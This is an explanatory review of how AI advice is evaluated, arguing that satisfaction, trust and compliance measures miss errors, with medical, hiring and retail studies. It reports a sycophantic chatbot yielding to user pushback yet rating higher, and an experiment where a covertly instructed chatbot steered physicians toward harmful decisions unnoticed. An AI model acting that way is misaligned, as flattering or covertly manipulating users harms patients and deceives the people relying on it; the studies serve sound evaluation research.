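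Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the conversations on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Participants also found the objective version less respectful than any of the others.

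The baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions, perhaps because the baseline was already flattering. On one test where a neutral model would match the user's stated view about half the time, the baseline matched it 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

These results don't show that participants preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and the participants never saw the accuracy test. The researchers had also told the objective version to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. A version that corrected people just as firmly but more warmly might have closed much of the gap.

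A second group of 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader scored the quality of the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores did not differ significantly between versions. However, the emails were easy to write, so better feedback may not have been able to improve them much.

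The experiment does show that a model that gives way under pressure can score higher on a satisfaction survey than one that doesn't. Anyone choosing between the baseline and the objective version on these ratings would have picked the baseline, with no reason to suspect that it was 22 points less accurate when users pushed back.

### What surveys are good for

Surveys are still useful for questions that are hard to answer without them. Logs record what people do with recommendations they see, but not why some staff never open the software. If a hospital buys an accurate system and half its doctors ignore it, the hospital needs to ask them why. Low trust in an accurate system is a sign of disuse, and the hospital might respond by showing doctors how the system has performed on their own past cases.

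Surveys can also explain behaviour that looks the same in a log. Suppose nurses on each of two wards override 60% of alerts. On one ward they think the alerts are wrong, while on the other they think the alerts are right but arrive after the nurses have given the drug. More evidence of accuracy might help on the first ward but would do nothing on the second. Scharowski and colleagues make the related point that if trust is an attitude, a study that measures only what people do hasn't measured trust.

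Ratings may also help predict adoption. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the advice people trusted more was also the advice they were more willing to seek again. The experiments measured this willingness as a stated intention rather than through actual use, but companies have good reason to care about it. People may soon stop using even an accurate assistant if it leaves them feeling disrespected.

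Trust questionnaires can detect poor performance if it is obvious enough. In the videos that Scharowski and colleagues used, the good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Whether the AI worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores, which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but few failures in a hospital are as easy to spot as these.

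### Warranted trust

High trust in an AI system is good only if the system deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Scharowski and colleagues, call trust "warranted" when it matches the system's trustworthiness and "unwarranted" when it does not. The same applies to distrust. If an AI performs badly, people are right to distrust it, and persuading them to trust it would do harm. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should aim to increase either trust in trustworthy AI or distrust in untrustworthy AI.

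A survey measures only trust, so an evaluator has to measure trustworthiness separately. One approach is to vary the system's quality and see whether trust changes with it. A hospital could have one group of doctors practise on past cases with the normal software and another with a version that makes twice as many mistakes. If the average trust rating is 5.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, the doctors are responding to quality. If the ratings are 5.5 and 5.4, their trust depends on something else, such as the manufacturer's reputation or the look of the screen.

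The reverse test changes only how the same system is presented. In the experiment with photographs and ingredient lists, the AI was right 75% of the time with either explanation, so its accuracy could not account for the extra trust that the lists produced. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

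User surveys can't replace checking the AI's answers, because users can report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose an AI reads 100 X-rays and gets 20 wrong, but the doctors using it notice only 5 of the mistakes. To them it seems to be right 95% of the time, and they may rate it highly. If an update adds fluent explanations that make the errors more plausible, the doctors might notice only 2. Their trust could then rise, along with the survey scores and the number of recommendations they follow, even though the AI still gets 20 wrong.

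## Controlled experiments on following right and wrong advice

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can detect mistakes that users don't notice and therefore can't report. They usually choose cases with known answers, give participants right advice on some and wrong advice on others, and count how often participants follow each kind.

The experimenter also needs to know what people would have decided without the advice. Most researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, but another way is to have some participants work on similar cases without the AI's advice.

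*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which physicians saw an AI's diagnostic suggestions with consultations in which the software generated suggestions but hid them. When the suggestions were displayed, the AI was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those 51 (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, the AI was wrong in 47 consultations, and physicians still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%). Over-reliance on the AI can therefore account for only about 16 of the 57 percentage points, and the sample was too small to rule out that displaying the advice had no effect.

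### Explanations for right and wrong advice

A good explanation of a bad answer can make people more likely to accept it, even though designers often add explanations to help people notice when the AI's reasoning is bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on diagnosis in which laypeople's accuracy fell most, by about 21%, when the AI was wrong and gave a fluent explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

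An earlier experiment found less resistance among clinicians. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure, as Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, recounts. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias. Some predictions came with an explanation that highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. McKnight's Senior Living gives the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

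| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations didn't make the biased model more harmful, though they might have with laypeople. They recovered only about two of the eleven points clinicians had lost, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Even when shown which part of the image the model had used, most clinicians evidently couldn't work out that its prediction was unsound.

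### When outcomes contradict the AI

A physician who follows bad advice might still learn that it is bad by seeing what happens to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

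The classification was false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. But the 105 participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At those recovery rates, about five fewer of the 30 patients with the low-sensitivity label would recover than if they had received the drug as often as those labelled highly sensitive.

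Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. Participants' ratings averaged 70 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, so on average they were nearly accurate for the patients they had undertreated.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. The recovery rate was set at 70% with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 participants gave the drug to 78% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. They had therefore accepted a false classification and come to believe that the drug worked.

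Participants had all the information they needed to find the AI's error, but their own treatment choices made it harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the average participant treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. Given the true recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who counted only recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, participants had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups.

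In the second experiment, about 21 patients would recover in each group, so counting all recoveries would not have misled participants. But about 16 of those patients in the highly sensitive group would have taken the drug, compared with about 8 in the other group. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people credit a treatment when they use it often and patients often recover. Participants who treated nearly everyone labelled highly sensitive also had little chance to learn that those patients would have recovered without the drug.

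When people comply with a false classification, the resulting records can seem to confirm it. If a hospital gave a useful drug mainly to patients an AI recommended for it, those patients would do better than the others, even if the AI had chosen them at random.

Trust ratings would not have identified the people the labels misled. After the first experiment, participants rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average and completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. The researchers expected the labels to have more influence on people with more trust, but found no significant relationship between either measure and treatment decisions.

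Believing the labels may have been sensible at first. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the AI, and participants had no medical histories or other evidence to check it against. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human expert, so the results may reflect trust in classifications from any source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which suggests that medical training gave little protection in this task. A doctor who knew the disease might have become suspicious sooner.

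### High agreement, varying benefit

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues had one bad AI. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compared four diagnostic studies, with more than 300 clinicians in total, to see how agreement relates to benefit when the AI is mostly right. An earlier section compared the overrides in two of these studies, which used knee MRI scans and spinal X-rays. In the third, 21 medical professionals interpreted 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In the fourth, 274 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos. In all four studies, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

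| Study | AI accuracy | Agreement rate | Share of agreements that were wrong | Odds of error without AI ÷ odds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 80% | 81% | 11% | 1.21 |
| ECG | 70% | 79% | 27% | 1.61 |
| Spinal X-ray | 78% | 72% | 4% | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 71% | 9% | 1.06 |

The AI's advice halved the odds of error for X-rays, cut them by about a sixth for endoscopy and hardly changed them for MRI. An evaluator with only the agreement rates would miss this, because agreement was highest for endoscopy and almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies. On ECGs, participants agreed with the AI almost as often as in the endoscopy study, but more than a quarter of those agreements were on a wrong answer.

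The ECG readers still benefited because they had more room to improve. On their own they were right 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI. Novices who saw only the AI's diagnosis changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI's, and they were among those who gained most. The case for compliance is strongest when, as here, the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises.

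In the MRI study, half the scans also came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI's output. Specialists agreed with the AI in 70% of cases with the maps and 73% without them. When they agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time with the maps and 7% without. The maps did not make specialists more compliant, but they may have led them to follow more wrong advice. Differences between the scans with and without maps could account for some of the gap.

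Since agreement rates include answers that matched from the start, Campagner and colleagues also calculated an "influence index":

influence index = chance-corrected agreement between the final answer and the AI − chance-corrected agreement between the first answer and the AI

Chance correction rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose Anna, Ben and the AI each find a fracture in half the X-rays. Each doctor would then agree with the AI 50% of the time by chance. Anna's agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 87% after she sees its advice. Corrected for chance, it rises from (70 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.40 to (87 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.74. Her influence index is the difference, 0.34.

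Ben's index is also 0.34, because his agreement rises by the same amount, but the advice raises Anna's accuracy by 13 points and Ben's by only one. Like the switch fraction, the index counts moves towards wrong advice as well as right advice. It can show that an AI is persuasive, meaning that it can move people towards an answer whether or not the answer is correct.

The index was 0.27 for X-rays, 0.18 for ECGs, 0.13 for endoscopy and zero for MRI. Campagner and colleagues treat the high values as evidence that clinicians benefited. The index alone can't establish this, but the odds of error support it for these four studies, since they fall in the same order. The zero for MRI is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, which gives a positive index for every subgroup of radiologists.

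### Planting errors in a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can give a doctor a diagnosis with reasons, some of them invented. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors cope with this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians had access to the unmodified recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

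One case involved a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of nerves and muscles. According to Bihorac, the altered recommendation was for a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in her case file. A physician could have caught the error by checking the file.

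According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so a log of consultations would have made the unmodified and flawed recommendations look equally successful. But physicians with the unmodified recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed ones. Blinded reviewers also scored the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, and gave the two groups average scores of 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

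Those averages combine cases with flawed and sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, physicians with access to the flawed advice were still right on about 62% of the cases where it was wrong, but their error rate on those cases rose about fourfold. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

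As Bihorac points out, the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Without the course, the results might have been worse. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless took the trial to mean that training made no difference to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output uncritically.

Ashoo also reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They caught 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They were no better at spotting errors when the stakes for the patient were higher. Counting caught errors measures checking more directly than scoring a final diagnosis does, because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis without noticing an invented test result.

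A later trial suggests that warnings about particular recommendations can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used the same basic design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating, averaged from three other language models, with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

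The result is promising, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If ChatGPT recommends ALS only because a researcher edited its answer, a second model is likely to disagree. But if several models misread a case in the same way, the lights could all be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

### An AI that tries to mislead

The planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were fixed text, whereas a chatbot can also respond to doubts and argue for its advice. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment in which 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions about simulated patients in neurological intensive care with help from a conversational AI. The researchers used the same model with two sets of instructions. One kept its advice in line with expert consensus, and the other told it to steer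 physicians covertly towards harmful choices.

Under the adversarial instructions, physicians made the harmful choice at 49% of the decision points the researchers had targeted, compared with 2% under the other instructions. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision when they used the adversarial AI, and seniority did not clearly protect them.

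Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and only two suspected that it was systematically steering them. A satisfaction survey or trust questionnaire would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. Compliance would have been an even worse measure, because it would have counted each harmful decision the AI induced as a success.

These figures overstate the effect of ordinary mistakes, because most chatbots aren't meant to harm patients and their mistakes don't come with arguments chosen to hide them. The 2% rate also comes from physicians who had good advice rather than physicians working alone, so part of the difference may come from the helpful version preventing errors. Still, the experiment shows that physicians' knowledge was not enough to protect them from a persuasive model's bad advice, even on cases they mostly decided correctly with a helpful model.

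### Does the source of the advice matter?

Physicians may not treat advice from an AI more cautiously than advice from a colleague, even though such caution might protect them. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist.

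*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites two other papers in which people gave AI advice lower ratings but followed it just as much. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result with advice about personal disputes, where an AI label lowered trust in the advice but not its influence.

Equal adoption of AI and specialist advice could reassure a developer worried about algorithm aversion, but whether it is good for patients depends on how accurate the advice is. Physicians are right to ignore the label if the AI and the specialist are equally accurate. But if the AI is right 70% of the time and the specialist 90%, adopting advice from both at the same rate means accepting more mistakes from the AI. An experiment has to vary both the label and the correctness of the advice to show whether people respond to either.

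### When following the AI improved decisions

The results are much more favourable when the AI is good and its users need the help. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed diseases from images of the eardrum, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their diagnoses. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The net gain of 338 correct diagnoses raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points.

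Clinicians and the AI initially disagreed in 499 cases. The clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of them, or 79%, and were then right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors accepted the AI's answer less often than residents did, but they were not clearly better at rejecting advice. After a rejection, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

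An evaluator who measured success by acceptance would have correctly concluded that the AI helped here. The high acceptance rate came with a large improvement because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the clinician.

The clinicians probably still did no better than the AI would have done alone. They improved on it in the 33 cases where they rejected its answer and ended up right. But in another 33 cases they started with the right diagnosis, which the AI also gave, and then changed to a wrong one. They also did worse than the AI in any other case where they rejected its right diagnosis for a wrong one. So the study is good evidence that the AI helped clinicians, but it doesn't show complementarity.

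Clinicians abandoned 46 right diagnoses, 33 of them even though the AI agreed. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would not count those 33. Wrong advice could account for at most the other 13.

Chatbots have also helped physicians in open-ended work. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which physicians with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient care tasks than colleagues without it. The trial ran from late 2023 to April 2024, so the chatbot was much weaker than current ones. Physicians with access also spent more time on each case, which may have contributed to their better decisions. If so, some of the benefit came from the chatbot prompting them to think for longer, not from its advice.

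This trial compared decisions made with and without the chatbot, instead of counting how much of its advice physicians took. That comparison is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to provide a chatbot. A second experiment could then give physicians both right and wrong advice to identify which mistakes they fail to catch.

### How far the results carry over to practice

Many experiments on AI advice use members of the public, who may have little knowledge to help them judge it. The physician studies reduce this problem but don't settle how much expertise helps. Experienced doctors resisted bad explanations in the experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, but seniority didn't clearly protect doctors against the adversarial chatbot. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and the advice were very different. A doctor who can recognise a wrong diagnosis in a familiar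 kind of case may not notice when a chatbot misdirects a long series of choices.

Some of the AIs are also simulations. In the ECG, MRI and endoscopy studies, for example, researchers arranged the AI's answers in advance to reach a set accuracy. The ECG readers saw explanations written by a cardiologist, 40% of which were deliberately incorrect or not fully relevant. This lets researchers control the errors, but real AIs' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they rarely have to justify an override to a manager.

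Error rates in these experiments are often far higher than a hospital would tolerate. In one arm of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half the recommendations contained errors, and the classification in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues was useless throughout. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the resulting averages are a poor guide to the overall effect of a good AI.

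A fairer estimate weights the results for right and wrong advice by how often each would occur in practice. Assuming again that the physicians in Pakistan were right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and about 62% with flawed advice, their overall accuracy would be about 89% if only 5% of recommendations were flawed, compared with 76% in the trial. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, without explanations, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so clinicians would break even if about one prediction in five came from the biased model. If the share were smaller, they would gain from using the AI, even though they were poor at detecting its bias.

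Such estimates assume that people would respond to each error the same way if errors were rare. Vinas and colleagues note that studies reporting successful teamwork usually involve AIs with low error rates, but a low rate may also make people less watchful. A physician who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one than a participant who has just caught two mistakes in six recommendations. Testing this directly with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would require each physician to make about 1,000 decisions to encounter ten mistakes.

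## Field studies of workplaces that follow or override algorithms

Algorithms in workplaces make mistakes at their natural rate, and the people who use them may have to answer for the results. Field studies can therefore show what happens to profits, staff turnover or children's safety when people follow or override advice. But researchers seldom control who overrides what, so they often struggle to tell whether overrides caused a bad result or just accompanied it. The best field evidence in favour of compliance comes from studies of hiring, stock and prices.

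### Hiring against a test's advice

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms bought an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating and could ignore it. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training.

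The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for lasting differences between locations and for changes over time. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This is fairly good evidence that the test caused the improvement, although the firms that buy such tests may be the ones with the most to gain from them.

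Even if the test was useful, overriding it could sometimes help, so the researchers also looked at what happened when managers went against it. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. If three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each, two greens are passed over for the yellow hire, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have passed over three greens for each, making six exceptions, the maximum. The manager's exception rate is therefore two out of six, or 33%.

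The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test lengthened stays by just over 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

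Nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so this part of the study can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment could. The data also recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who offered the job to every green applicant, got turned down by all of them and then hired a yellow would seem to have overridden the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often, and found similar results.

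They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later one. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they hired first should have stayed longer. But compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

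The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have been a reason to accept shorter stays. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires.

This is strong evidence that managers overrode the test too often, but not that they should never have overridden it. A manager who makes ten exceptions could be right about the first three and wrong about the rest, and her average would still look poor. Hoffman and colleagues therefore suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, and warn that limits could be bad for managers who know something useful.

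### Stock and prices

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a car parts retailer tested how letting its merchants override a data-driven tool affected profits. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. An experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of managers who chose how often to override, if the products with and without overrides were otherwise alike.

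Merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products, so the average combined gains and losses. This is probably because the tool has years of sales records to learn from for an old part but few for a newer one, and a merchant may have heard from customers or suppliers that demand for the newer part is about to rise. Banning overrides would have avoided the losses but given up the gains.

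George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes another way to divide the work. The retailer's buyers could choose which products to stock, and the algorithm could then use their choices to decide how much to send to each store. The calculation would include the buyers' knowledge from the start, so they would have less reason to override the result.

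The third study concerns Zara, the Spanish clothing chain. During its clearance sales, a manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices. Zara built a system that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. When Zara tried it in two countries in 2008, revenue from clearance sales rose by 5.8%. Managers' pay increased with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations when it introduced the system in other countries.

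*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers often overrode a system that recommended sale prices for Zara stores. In the winter sales of 2010, they followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where another firm ran them under a franchise. Most of the overrides were deeper price cuts than the system recommended.

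Before the system existed, managers usually cut a price when the stock wasn't on course to sell out by the end of the sale. But selling everything cheaply can bring in less money than selling most of it at a higher price. The overrides fitted the old habit, with managers deviating from the new system more often, and by larger amounts, when stock was selling slowly. The chance of an override rose by almost one percentage point for each extra week the stock would take to run out.

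Workload affected compliance too. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the system more, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less. The franchise managers may have accepted recommendations because they had no time to set the prices themselves. If so, their compliance would rise in a busy week even if the quality of the recommendations and the managers' opinion of them stayed the same.

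Zara then changed the screen twice to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue. In 2011 it began showing managers a score for the revenue they had earned, which had no detectable effect on adherence. In 2012 it added each manager's score from the previous year for comparison. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to adherence among managers of Zara's own stores.

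Every manager got the new screen at the same time, so there was no control group. The researchers compared franchise managers with own-store managers because the own-store managers had helped to develop the system, whereas for franchise managers the changes came from outside. The estimate is reliable only if adherence in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Among franchise managers, adherence rose by 15.3 points for those who had complied least before the second change and fell by 4.7 points for those who had complied most. Some of this may be chance, since people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next.

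The link between adherence and revenue is weaker. Both were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but the products and countries had also changed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers deviated, but did not calculate how much money each override gained or lost. The best evidence that Zara's system made money is still the pilot in two countries, which tested the whole system and not the value of following it in every case.

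### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Staff overrode the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child-protection tool described earlier, in many cases where it was wrong. Allegheny County's call screeners, who decide which reports to investigate, see a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

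After the tool went live in August 2016, a fault caused it to calculate some scores from wrong data. Some database queries returned zero instead of the correct value, such as a count of earlier contacts with the family. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). They could then check what screeners did when the displayed score was too high or too low.

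Screeners clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different calls. Among calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners were also less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed it, but 57% of those where the recalculated score showed that it should not have appeared. The gap is modest, and screeners still followed most of the false labels. But each override required a supervisor's approval, so complying was easier.

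Screeners were better at noticing risk the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations gave some support to these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

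An evaluator who looked only at agreement with the displayed scores would have counted these overrides as failures to adopt the tool. Training the screeners to comply more would have left more at-risk children without a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did so well because they heard the call itself, could open the county's original records, which still held the right data, and had learned to assess families before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always worked with a score, might be less able to notice when it was wrong.

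The study is limited as evidence against using compliance to measure success. It examined past decisions, and it counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, not if the tool had misjudged the child. The study therefore shows that screeners could correct faulty data, which is easier than improving on a working model. Many of the errors were also small, and screeners showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high unless it was in the highest range.

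### When overrides point to bad alerts

Hospital staff override some kinds of alert more than 90% of the time, and nearly all overrides of certain kinds of alert are appropriate, as an earlier section described. A high override rate may therefore indicate bad alerts rather than careless staff.

McCoy and colleagues proposed in 2012 that expert reviewers should judge each alert and the clinician's response to it separately. They read the patient's record and decide whether the alert was appropriate, then whether the clinician responded appropriately. Acting on an inappropriate alert counts as a mistake because it may harm the patient, for example by withholding a drug they need.

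Suppose two hospitals each record 100 alerts and 90 overrides:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alerts followed | 9 | 6 |
| Appropriate alerts overridden | 1 | 54 |
| Inappropriate alerts overridden | 89 | 36 |
| Inappropriate alerts followed | 1 | 4 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate responses | 98% | 42% |

The staff of Hospital A are doing almost everything right, and the hospital should switch off or redesign most of its alerts. If it told staff to override less, they would have to accept bad advice, because they already accept all but one of the appropriate alerts. Hospital B also has too many inappropriate alerts, but its main problem is that staff dismiss good ones, and it needs to ask them why.

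The method takes more work than counting clicks because experts have to read the records, and they can disagree. An alert may correctly warn that two drugs interact, and a doctor may prescribe both anyway because the patient has taken them together for years and has regular blood tests. A reviewer who looked only at whether the warning was true would count the override as a mistake. Reviewers who know that a patient later came to harm may judge the doctor too harshly, so it is better to hide the outcome until they have assessed the decision.

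### Compliance as a staff target

The Zara and child-welfare staff could override their systems, though this sometimes took extra effort. Other employers have required staff to follow an algorithm closely. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, had told its case managers to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation close to the length an algorithm predicted. The patients were mostly older people recovering from serious illness or injury, and the insurer stopped paying for their care when it decided they no longer needed it.

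UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and was not used to decide coverage. It said coverage decisions followed the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others, including breach of contract, to go ahead.

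A target like this makes the agreement rate useless as a measure of quality, however the courts rule on coverage. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a patient will need 17 days of rehabilitation, but her case manager thinks she needs 25. If the case manager would miss a target by saying so, an evaluator can't tell from a decision to end the stay after 17 days whether the prediction was right.

The target can also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If the algorithm predicts a 17-day stay and the patient goes home because payment stops on day 17, the recorded stay matches the prediction. An analyst who compared predicted with actual stays would find a near-perfect match, even if many patients went home too early. To detect the problem, the analyst would need to measure outcomes that the target doesn't directly determine, such as how many patients could walk unaided a month later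 or had to return to hospital.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Staff may also comply to protect themselves. Doctors who override an AI and turn out to be wrong could find it harder to defend themselves in court, according to research described in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In the study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 members of the public acted as jurors and read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

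The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. Some read that it had found the abnormality, others that it had missed it too, and a control group read nothing about AI. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage who sided with the patient in each version:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
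|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear readings are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

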